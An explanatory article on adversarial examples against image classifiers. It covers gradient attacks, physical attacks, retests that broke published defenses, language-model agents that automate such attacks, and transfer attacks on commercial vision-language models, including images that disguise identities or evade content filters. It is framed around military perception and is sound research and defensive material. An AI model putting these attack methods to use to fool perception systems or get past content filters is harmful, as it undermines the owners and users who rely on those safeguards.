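# Attack–defense asymmetry in adversarial machine learning and the prospects for robust military perception

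## How image-recognition systems are fooled, and what a military needs from them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to make those systems withstand them. It centers on adversarial examples, which Goodfellow (2018) defines as inputs that an attacker has intentionally designed to make a model err. In image recognition, the typical example is a photograph with a pattern too faint for a person to notice that causes the model to mislabel it. Researchers have proposed many defenses, but according to NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, stronger attacks then broke them. This matters to armed forces because they use such models to search imagery and steer weapons, and their opponents have good reason to fool the models.

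In adversarial machine learning, the attacker is whoever tries to fool a model, and the defender is whoever owns the model and wants it to keep working. On a battlefield, these meanings are often the reverse of the usual ones. A crew that paints its truck to hide it from a drone is defending itself in the war, but in machine-learning terms it is the attacker and the army flying the drone is the defender.

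### From pixels to a label

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A color picture 224 pixels on a side contains 150,528 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A neural network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. It feeds the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces one score per class ("truck", "tree", "tank"), and the network outputs the class with the highest score. An object detector also outputs a box around each object it finds.

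Training sets a network's weights automatically. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot explain in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that a learning algorithm approximates the mapping from inputs to outputs by analyzing examples; Google's Inception classifier learned from millions of labeled images. Training uses a loss, $L$, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each measuring how much $L$ would change if that weight rose a little. Training repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that lowers $L$.

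An attacker can use the same method to change the image instead of the weights. The attacker computes the slope of $L$ with respect to each *pixel* and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises $L$.

Attacks on learned classifiers predate deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the first work to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Gradient attacks on neural networks followed in 2013, and NIST credits two groups that worked independently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper later posted online, used gradient descent to make malicious PDF files evade detection. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest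 change to each image that would make the network assign it a chosen label, and always found one that was hard to see. With such changes, they got the network to label a set of unrelated photographs as ostriches.

The changes had to be computed, since random ones do very little. Szegedy and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits to 0% with distortions of about 0.06, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but a classifier still got 51% right.

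### The gradient step, with numbers

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the attack to one line, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered one, and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. The sign function keeps the direction of each slope but not its size, so every pixel value moves up or down by the full $\varepsilon$.

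An invented truck detector takes four pixel values as input, multiplies them by the weights (1, −2, 1.5, −0.5), and adds the results to a constant of −0.2. It outputs "truck" when the total score is above zero. An image with pixel values (0.60, 0.40, 0.50, 0.30) scores 0.60 − 0.80 + 0.75 − 0.15 − 0.20 = 0.20, so the output is "truck". To raise the loss, the attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises those with negative ones. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, the image becomes (0.55, 0.45, 0.45, 0.35), the score falls to −0.05, and the detector no longer outputs "truck". Of the sixteen ways to move all four pixels up or down by 0.05, only this one takes the score below zero, which is why random noise is a poor attack.

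More pixels make the attacker's work easier. If a linear model has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score moves it by $\varepsilon m n$. The effect grows with the number of inputs, while the change to each one stays tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a large image classifier with $\varepsilon$ = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. In a linear model with 150,528 inputs and weights that all have size 0.01, changes of that size would move the score by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by about 0.03, because they mostly cancel.

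Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that common designs behave linearly enough for the argument to hold, because designers make them that way to ease training. Their evidence is that such a crude attack works. On handwritten digits with $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, the attack raised a simple linear model's error rate in telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

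On a curved loss surface the slopes change as the image changes, and one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, and $\Pi$ ("projection") moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the limit. In the four-pixel example, five steps of 0.01 produce the same altered image as before, and a sixth changes nothing because the projection undoes it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the losses it reached were nearly the same every time. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better,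 and the procedure remains the standard test.

### What the attacker may know and change

No model can resist an attacker who may do anything, since that attacker could replace a picture of a truck with a picture of a cow. Any claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without one, a defense often cannot be falsified. Researchers usually use the limit described above, that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Carlini and colleagues concede that this limit matches real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails even under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

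A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker has no access to the internals but may be able to submit images and observe the outputs. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security (2018)* argues that any compelling threat model must at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows everything about how the defense works except a small secret that the defender can easily replace, like a cryptographic key. An army that loses drones over enemy territory has another reason to assume this, since a captured drone may carry the model.

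An attacker without the model can also train a substitute, alter images to fool it, and hope that they fool the real one too, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found transfer in their first experiments, but its success varied. A network with two hidden layers erred on 48.1% of digits altered to fool one linear classifier, but on only 2% of digits altered, with smaller changes, to fool a different one. Transfer still works on current systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary projected gradient descent to alter pictures against public image models, then tried them on closed commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across six models, their attempts to disguise a person's identity or evade a content filter succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time.

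An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense it must beat. Suppose a defense flattens the loss surface around each image, so that the gradient is close to zero and projected gradient descent has little to follow. Existing attacks fail, and the defense looks strong. But the same images still fool the model, and an attacker who understands the defense can find them with a different loss function or by querying the model. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use.

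Such testing measures robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. If a model gets 90 of 100 images right and the attack causes errors on 50 of those, its robust accuracy is 40%. This figure is an upper bound, because a better attack may be found later. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, attribute the weakness of existing defenses to a lack of verification, as opposed to testing. A certified defense provides some verification through a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. NIST notes that one family of these methods lowers accuracy and another requires heavy computation. A proof about small pixel changes also does not cover physical changes such as a net thrown over a truck.

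### Between the pixel and the camera

The attacks described so far edit an image file directly. Someone who wants to fool a drone can only alter an object, and distance, angle, light and camera noise then change the picture again, which can weaken the attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) measured part of this effect in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and ran the Inception classifier on the photographs. In the runs below, no pixel could change by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels, and each row is based on 102 randomly chosen images.

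| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photos of altered prints | Accuracy on photos of clean prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Repeated steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Repeated steps toward the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that altered images in repeated steps was nearly perfect on digital files but lost most of its effect once the images were printed and photographed with a phone, while the cruder attack lost none. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps exploit subtler patterns, which the camera tends to destroy. They also tested under easy conditions, photographing the pages in indoor light with the phone held roughly straight above them.

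An attacker can allow for changes in the camera's view. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples (2017)* reports that standard attacks do not consistently survive changes of viewpoint, and introduces a method that optimizes the alteration over a range of transformations at once. The method produced a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier classified as a rifle from many angles. Such alterations are easier to see, but a truck crew hardly needs them to be faint, because faintness matters only where a person is looking.

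### What a military asks its models to see

Military perception covers at least three different jobs. In surveillance, a model goes through satellite pictures or hours of drone video and marks vehicles or buildings for an analyst, who can usually look again. The second job is interpreting images from synthetic aperture radar, which builds them from radio echoes and so works at night and through cloud. NIST counts radar, along with infrared, as image data, so the mathematics above applies, but the attacker has to make the alteration out of something that reflects radio waves, so ordinary paint will not work. The third job is guidance in a drone's last seconds of flight, when jamming may have cut the link to the pilot and a model on board has to keep track of the target by itself, with nobody able to correct it. The attacker's problem is also harder than in the laboratory, because the target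 grows from a few pixels to most of the frame and a pattern may have to work at every size along the way.

An attacker can hide a real truck so that the detector misses it, or use a wooden decoy to cause a false alarm. Each false alarm wastes a missile or an hour of an analyst's time. Biggio and Roli make a related distinction between attacks that evade detection but leave the system otherwise working, and attacks that make the system unusable for its legitimate users. A few decoys waste a few missiles, but enough of them could make the system unusable because operators stop trusting it. The defender cannot easily reduce one error without increasing the other. Raising the confidence the detector needs before it marks a truck will reject some decoys, but it also makes real trucks easier to hide.

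### The asymmetry claim

Put simply, the defender must handle every input and commits first, while the attacker needs one input that works and chooses it afterwards. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, used adversarial examples to illustrate why attack seems the easier side. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal": the defender has to show that *no* attack succeeds, and the attacker refutes that with a single success. Mądry and colleagues express the contest in a formula that has the order of moves built in:

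$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The defender picks the weights $\theta$ to make the average loss small. Once the weights are fixed, the attacker takes each image $x$ with true label $y$ and picks the change $\delta$ from the permitted set $S$ that makes the loss largest.

It is less clear whether a war follows this order. A truck crew usually cannot query the drone's model, may not know which model it faces, and learns that its painted pattern failed only when the drone hits. The crew may also commit first, if it paints the truck in March and the drone arrives in May with new software. There is little evidence from the field. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up its *SABER* program to test the military's own AI systems by attacking them. The program starts from the premise that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks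 in operational settings.

Militaries face three possible outcomes. They may achieve enough robustness for a given task, through better training or through proofs. Failing that, they may confine AI to uncontested roles, in which an opponent cannot see the model's errors, cannot influence them or gains nothing from them. Or they may field systems that they know an opponent can fool, and keep updating them. Spam filtering followed the third course. Biggio and Roli recount that spammers began putting their text inside images in 2005. Filters learned to read that text, and spammers then added visual noise, until filters that had learned from visual features caught that as well. Image spam declined and the spammers moved on to other tricks. Email survived because one missed message does little harm and a provider can change its filter centrally. A drone that misses has more serious consequences,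 and new software has to reach the front before the other side changes its vehicles' appearance again, for example by repainting its trucks.

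## Studies that retested published defenses, 2017 to 2026

Published robust accuracy is an upper bound, so finding out how well a defense works requires someone else to attack it again more carefully. Between 2017 and 2020, three studies did this for 32 proposed defenses. The researchers designed attacks for each defense and compared the remaining protection with what its designers had reported. Only a handful of the 32 defenses kept most of their reported protection.

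Most of the tests used two small image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains 70,000 grayscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 color images, each 32 pixels on a side, of ten kinds of object, including trucks and airplanes. A few tests used ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs that are much harder to classify.

### Ten ways to spot an altered image

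By 2017 most attempts to classify altered images correctly had failed, and researchers turned to detecting altered images and refusing to classify them, which looked easier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. Some used a second neural network trained to tell altered images from natural ones. Others looked for statistical traces of tampering in the pixels or in the classifier's inner layers, or checked whether blurring the image changed its label.

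Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers: one who does not know that a detector exists, one who has its full parameters, and one who knows its design but has to train a copy on other data. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed even against the attacker who did not know about them, because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. One detector, which used data from the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of images altered by simple methods. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of unaltered images.

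To beat a detector they knew, Carlini and Wagner treated "altered" as one more class. If the classifier has $N$ classes with scores $Z_F$, and the detector's score $Z_D$ is positive when it raises an alarm, the extra class gets the score

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

If the highest ordinary class score is 10, a detector score of 0.2 gives the extra class a score of 12, making it the top class, while a detector score of −0.2 gives it 8, leaving the ordinary class on top. The attacker runs gradient descent on all the scores together, toward a wrong ordinary class, and any image assigned to that class has fooled both the classifier and the detector. This attack completely defeated the inner-layer detector. It required changes that were 34% larger on average, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals.

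Another detector relied on the fact that altered MNIST digits have unusual weight on patterns that hardly vary among natural digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border around each digit, where pixel values are almost exactly zero in natural images and slightly higher after the attack. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, so the detector depended on a quirk of MNIST.

Carlini and Wagner considered only one of the ten detectors not completely broken. This detector runs the network many times, each time with random parts switched off, and flags the image if the outputs disagree. The extra-class attack failed against this detector, which still caught 60% of the altered images. They then sampled several fixed versions of the network and searched for one change that fooled all of them, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the change had to be about five times larger than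 without the detector, but it was still invisible. They called randomness the most promising direction for future work. They also found no known property that separates altered images from natural ones, and a later proof links the difficulty of detecting such images to that of classifying them.

### How a defense hides the gradient

A defense can stall projected gradient descent by flattening the loss around each image or by making the loss vary randomly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, calls this effect obfuscated gradients. The study retested nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

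The four-pixel truck detector from earlier, with weights (1, −2, 1.5, −0.5) and a constant of −0.2, illustrates the effect. Suppose it first rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. The image (0.60, 0.40, 0.50, 0.30) still scores 0.20. If an attacker changes any of these pixels by 0.01, rounding cancels the change. Every slope is therefore zero, and a standard gradient attack cannot find a direction in which to change the pixels. A designer who ran only that attack would report perfect robustness.

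An attacker who knows about the rounding ignores it when computing the slopes. The directions are the same as before, so the attacker lowers the first and third pixels and raises the other two. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.06, the image becomes (0.54, 0.46, 0.44, 0.36). The detector rounds this to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4), scores it at −0.30 and no longer outputs "truck". The rounding helped the attacker, since the altered image would have scored −0.10 without it. Rounding blocks changes smaller than 0.05 to the original image, because its values are all exact tenths, but a pixel that starts at 0.54 needs to move only 0.02 to round differently.

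Athalye and colleagues call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. A network computes forward from the image to the loss, and then backward from the loss to the slopes. The attacker runs the real defense on the forward pass and replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation only on the backward pass. Many defenses put a cleaning step $g$ in front of a classifier $f$, and the cleaned image is nearly the same as the original. The approximation can then simply be "no change", and the slope at an image $\hat{x}$ is

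$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack takes more steps, but over many steps it still gets there.

Some of the nine defenses used randomness to hide the gradient. One resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, and its designers dismissed an attack over many random settings as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues broke it by averaging the gradient over random draws at every step, the same method that produced the 3D-printed turtle. PixelDefend used a generative model to repair each image before classification. This long computation hid the gradient, because gradients computed backward through many steps tend to shrink toward zero or grow very large. Athalye and colleagues got around this with a smooth approximation.

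These are some of the results, with input transformations and random resizing tested on ImageNet and the other two on CIFAR-10:

| Defense | How it works | Accuracy under attack, as reported | Accuracy after the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations | Drops pixels and fills them in, or rebuilds the image from clean patches | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing | Resizes and pads each image at random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
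| PixelDefend | Repairs the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on images altered to fool an earlier model | 16% | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues fully broke six of the seven defenses and partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. They showed that Defense-GAN would fail completely if it always found the closest image, because the generative model can itself produce images that fool the classifier. In practice, it finds the closest image only approximately. This error made many of the attacks fail, and the overall success rate was 45%.

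### One defense, from 80% to 30%

Thermometer encoding had the most impressive claim of the nine. Its designers, Goodfellow among them, suspected that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, and tried to break that linearity. The encoding turns each pixel value into a row of binary digits, one per threshold, which fills up like a thermometer as the value rises. With ten thresholds, 0.62 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, while at 0.71 the seventh digit changes to 1.

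Ordinary gradient descent cannot run on such digits, so the designers wrote their own attack for them. On CIFAR-10, the encoding alone kept 50% accuracy when this attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.031. Adding adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, raised that accuracy to 80%. Adversarial training without the encoding reaches about 50%, so the encoding seemed to add about 30 points.

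In the designers' own tests, a white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but a black-box attack, using images altered to fool a different model, cut it to 67%. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must have missed images that fool the defended model. Athalye and colleagues list other signs that an attack is too weak. One large gradient step may work better than many small ones, random search may find images that gradient descent misses, or an attacker with no limit on the changes may still fail on some images.

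For the retest, they replaced each digit with a ramp on the backward pass. With ten thresholds, the $k$-th digit becomes

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/10,\; 0),\; 1)$$

For a pixel value of 0.69, the first six entries are 0.59, 0.49, 0.39, 0.29, 0.19 and 0.09, and the rest are zero. These six now change with the pixel value, so the attacker has gradients to follow again. Accuracy with the encoding alone fell from 50% to 0%. With adversarial training added, it fell from 80% to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training by itself. The combined model had trained on images from the designers' weak attack and had not learned to resist those from a stronger one.

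### Thirteen defenses whose designers had tried harder

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defense papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They retested thirteen recent defenses, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and got around all thirteen. Their attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

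Some designers had tested their defenses with attacks that stopped too early. Ensemble Diversity trains several networks to disagree about the wrong answers, in the hope that no single change will fool them all. Its designers reported 48.4% accuracy for $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, after attacks of ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy dropped to 26%. Fifty steps brought it to 20% and 250 steps to 10%. Attacking each image three times from different starting points lowered it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back toward the original, lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times lowered accuracy to zero.

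Others had given their adaptive attack the wrong goal. One detector, from a paper titled *The Odds are Odd*, adds noise to an image and raises an alarm if the class scores shift too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. It can detect standard gradient attacks, which push the model to unusually high confidence, and attacks that make the smallest possible change, which leave the image right next to the boundary between two classes. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered an image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. When they also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none of the attacks, a lower rate than its false alarms on unaltered images.

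The most deliberate case of a hidden gradient was k-Winners-Take-All. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, so even a tiny change to the image changes which values are kept, and the loss jumps from one plateau to the next. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10, in combination with adversarial training, was 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the slope over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps, which took about two million gradient computations per image. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that a defense that only slows attacks does not make the model more robust. The same applies when the attack is a pattern painted on a truck, because the crew needs to compute the pattern only once.

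### What survived, and whether the retests picked easy targets

Two of the nine defenses from 2018 held up: adversarial training, in the version by Mądry and colleagues, and its cascade variant. Neither hides the gradient, so gradient attacks run normally on these models, and they succeed about as often as the designers had reported. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack with perturbations limited to 0.031, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on unaltered images.

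Most of the accuracy that the thirteen later defenses kept under attack also comes from adversarial training. Mixup Inference blends each image with others and averages the outputs. Its designers reported roughly 57% accuracy under their adaptive attack, and the retest reduced this to 43.9%. But the underlying model was already adversarially trained and scored 42.5% without blending. Another defense used adversarially trained detectors, and its better version fell from 55% to 37%, lower than plain adversarial training. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, is a small exception. An ordinary network trained on such reconstructions kept 15% accuracy without adversarial training. When the designers added adversarial training, accuracy was 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone gets over 40%.

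All three research teams chose their own targets, and Carlini belonged to every team. If they had sought out weak defenses, the record would make defense look more hopeless than it is. The 2018 study left little room for this, because it covered every accepted paper at one conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. It excluded two papers with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness. Carlini and Wagner took the seven earliest papers on detection. Tramèr and colleagues used judgment in choosing theirs. They required acceptance at one of three leading conferences and a clear idea behind each defense, and where two defenses looked likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They report results for every defense on their initial list, including one they had expected to withstand their attacks. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defenses replied and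 confirmed the results.

A better objection to the 2017 study is that Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors, whose designers had not released their code even when asked. A rebuilt detector may be weaker than the original, though this is less likely because in several cases they reproduced the designers' good results against simple attacks. The two later studies had more of the original code, and Tramèr and colleagues had it for all thirteen defenses.

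This evidence covers a narrow set of conditions, though. Nearly all of these tests involve small changes to image files, and the attacks that broke the defenses mostly assume full knowledge of the model. Carlini and Wagner found that an attacker who trained a copy on separate data could still beat one of the retrained classifiers 98% of the time, but this attacker knew the design and had training data of the same size and quality. Tramèr and colleagues warn that attacks built on a copy often transfer poorly when the copy differs from the target, and that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A truck crew trying to fool a drone whose software it has never seen is in a worse position than these attackers.

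### Newer defenses

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) presents a classifier that takes several copies of each image as input. It shrinks the copies to different resolutions, adds noise, enlarges them, adds more noise, and randomly shifts their color and contrast. It also combines predictions from several inner layers of the network, using a rule meant to be more robust than a plain average. The aim is to force an attacker to mislead many resolutions and layers at once with a change too small to see. Three months later, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the noise, random transformations and voting hid the gradient, as they had in earlier defenses, and that the defense did not withstand adaptive attacks.

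Another line of work protects models that the attacker can only query. Such an attacker typically watches the margin, which is the score of the top class minus that of the runner-up, tries small changes and keeps those that reduce it. A 2022 defense called Adversarial Attack on Attackers falsifies the margin without changing the label. In its first version, a true margin $L$ appears as

$$2\lfloor L/\tau \rfloor \tau + \tau - L$$

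where $\tau$ is a fixed interval length and the brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau$ = 1, a true margin that falls from 2.3 to 2.1 appears to rise from 2.7 to 2.9, so the attacker throws away a change that was working. The obvious response is to keep the changes that seem to make things worse. The designers therefore published a second version in which the reported margin is sometimes reversed and sometimes not.

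Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, beat the second version with a simple attack that lowers the reported margin and reverses direction each time progress stops. Accuracy under attack on ImageNet fell from 61.7% to 41.5%. They propose a replacement in which the reported margin jumps between two branches, so that the attacker cannot tell which direction is right. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, take a similar approach and adjust the reported probabilities so that the gradient an attacker estimates from them points away from the true one.

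Both teams tested their defenses against their own adaptive attacks, but so had most designers of the thirteen defenses that failed in 2020. Even if the new defenses hold up, they would probably do little to protect a drone. They leave the classifier unchanged and disguise only its scores, so an attacker who has captured the model can remove the disguise. Fu and colleagues also note that their method makes no difference against attackers who see only the final label, and a truck crew usually can't see even the label.

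### Handing the attack to a language model

The retests took expert labor, and Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate it. Their informal rule was that for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. AutoAttack, the best automatic tool at the time, had been run on four of the thirteen defenses they retested. It only partly succeeded against two of those four, which the hand-built attacks broke completely.

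*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defenses without human help. Its agent broke 75% of the defenses written as tidy, homework-style exercises, but only 13% of the real ones. A stronger language model broke more of the real defenses (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%), so success on the exercises is a poor guide to success on the code that researchers publish.

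I think the 21% reflects a change in who can attack more than a change in what attacks can achieve. For about one in five published defenses, an adaptive attack required computing time rather than weeks of a specialist's work. These results date from March 2025, so newer models can probably break more.

Defenders can also run the same agent on their own model before fielding it and discard a weak defense. The agents work from published code, but an army does not publish its detector, so an opponent would first have to capture a copy or build a close substitute.

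### Deployed vision-language models

In October 2025, researchers reported that adaptive attacks also defeated most of the published language-model defenses they retested. Models that take both text and images share the older weakness to altered images. For the May 2026 attacks on commercial models described earlier, Zhang and colleagues deliberately used a technique from 2016. They prepared their images on public versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They present their success rates as a lower bound, since a determined attacker could test several altered images in private and use the one that works best.

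Safety training doesn't protect against images that cause misrecognition, because a model that describes the wrong thing in good faith is doing nothing it was trained to avoid. According to Zhang and colleagues, these attacks also transfer between models more consistently than images that carry hidden instructions or push a model into breaking its rules, which transfer unreliably. The difference arises because misrecognition attacks target basic visual features that many models share. If a military built an imagery assistant on a public vision model, an opponent could download the same model and practice attacks on it.

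Even when the attack works perfectly, checking other sources can expose the false claim. Zhang and colleagues considered a picture of a headline about a billionaire's death, altered so that Grok, a commercial model, would identify the person as Elon Musk. When the user asked whether someone famous had died, Grok rejected the story because it found nothing to corroborate it. When the user asked only who the picture showed, Grok named Musk, which together with the headline implied that he had died. An analyst who checks a model's answer against radar or a second satellite pass has the same kind of protection, but a drone in its last seconds of flight usually has only its camera to rely on.

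## Mathematical arguments that the attacker has the advantage

After so many defenses failed, theorists asked whether the designers had been careless or had attempted something impossible. Three arguments favor the attacker. First, in spaces with thousands of dimensions, even rare errors lie close to most inputs. Second, detecting altered images is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Third, the attacker moves after the defender has fixed the model. All three arguments are sound under their own assumptions, but some of those assumptions fit a battlefield better than others.

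### Rare errors in high dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, invented a task simple enough to analyze completely. Every data point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a network has to classify points by sphere. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Projected gradient descent still found errors on the inner sphere, at an average distance of only 0.18 from randomly chosen points. For comparison, among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

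A simpler case shows where these nearby errors come from. Each point has 3,072 values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squares of the values average 1, so a typical point lies √3072, or about 55, from the origin. If a classifier errs on 1% of these points, the defender wants the errors to be as far as possible from the correctly classified points. The best arrangement puts all the errors on one side of a flat boundary.

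Along any one direction, the points follow the standard bell curve, however many other dimensions there are. One percent of them lie beyond 2.33, so the boundary of the error region must be at 2.33. Half of all points lie above zero in that direction, and each of these is either already an error or within 2.33 units of one. Any other arrangement of the errors also puts at least half of all points within that distance. An attacker can therefore cause errors on at least half of all points by moving each one at most 2.33 units, about 4% of a point's typical length.

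Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, state the general rule, a form of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality:

$$\text{median distance to the nearest error} \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the error rate (below one half), $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so that $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33. The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the length of a typical point grows with that number, so the attacker's move becomes smaller relative to that length.

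Reducing the error rate helps the defender very slowly:

| Error rate | Half of all points lie within | As a share of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 units | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 units | 7% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 units | 9% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 units | 11% |
| about 1 in 10²³ | 10 units | 18% |

At the last of these rates, a system that classified a billion images a second would make one error every few million years, so no test could confirm the rate.

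Gilmer and colleagues proved a similar bound for their spheres and found that three different networks all came close to it. But one of them, whose structure was well suited to spheres, learned the task perfectly with unlimited training data, leaving no errors for an attacker to find. With only a million training points, the same network had an estimated error rate of about 1 in 10²⁰ and was still open to attack. So the bound applies only to models that make some errors, though in practice every image classifier does.

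### How far this applies to real images

Real photographs do not follow a bell curve. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a version for images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, which together fill a cube with one dimension per value. Choose any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random image from this class is either already misclassified or within a straight-line distance $\varepsilon$ of an image that the classifier labels differently, with a probability of at least

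$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

$U$ measures how tightly the images of the class cluster. It equals 1 if they are spread evenly over the whole cube, and grows as they are concentrated in a smaller part of it. For $U$ = 1 and $\varepsilon$ = 1, the probability is at least 99.97%, even though two random points in a 3,072-dimensional cube are typically about 23 units apart.

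The result then depends on $U$, which may be enormous for real images. Suppose each pixel value in pictures of trucks stayed within half its possible range. The class would then fill at most one part in 2³⁰⁷² of the cube, and $U$ would be at least 2³⁰⁷². With $U$ that large, the formula guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 18. But two pictures drawn uniformly at random from that class would typically be only 11 units apart, so an attacker allowed 18 units could replace the picture altogether.

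The formula is also uninformative for the usual per-pixel limit, since it gives a negative probability at $\varepsilon$ = 0.031, the value used in many of the CIFAR-10 tests. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that nobody can know the exact limits on robustness for real images, but they suspect that for complex images these limits are worse than intuition suggests.

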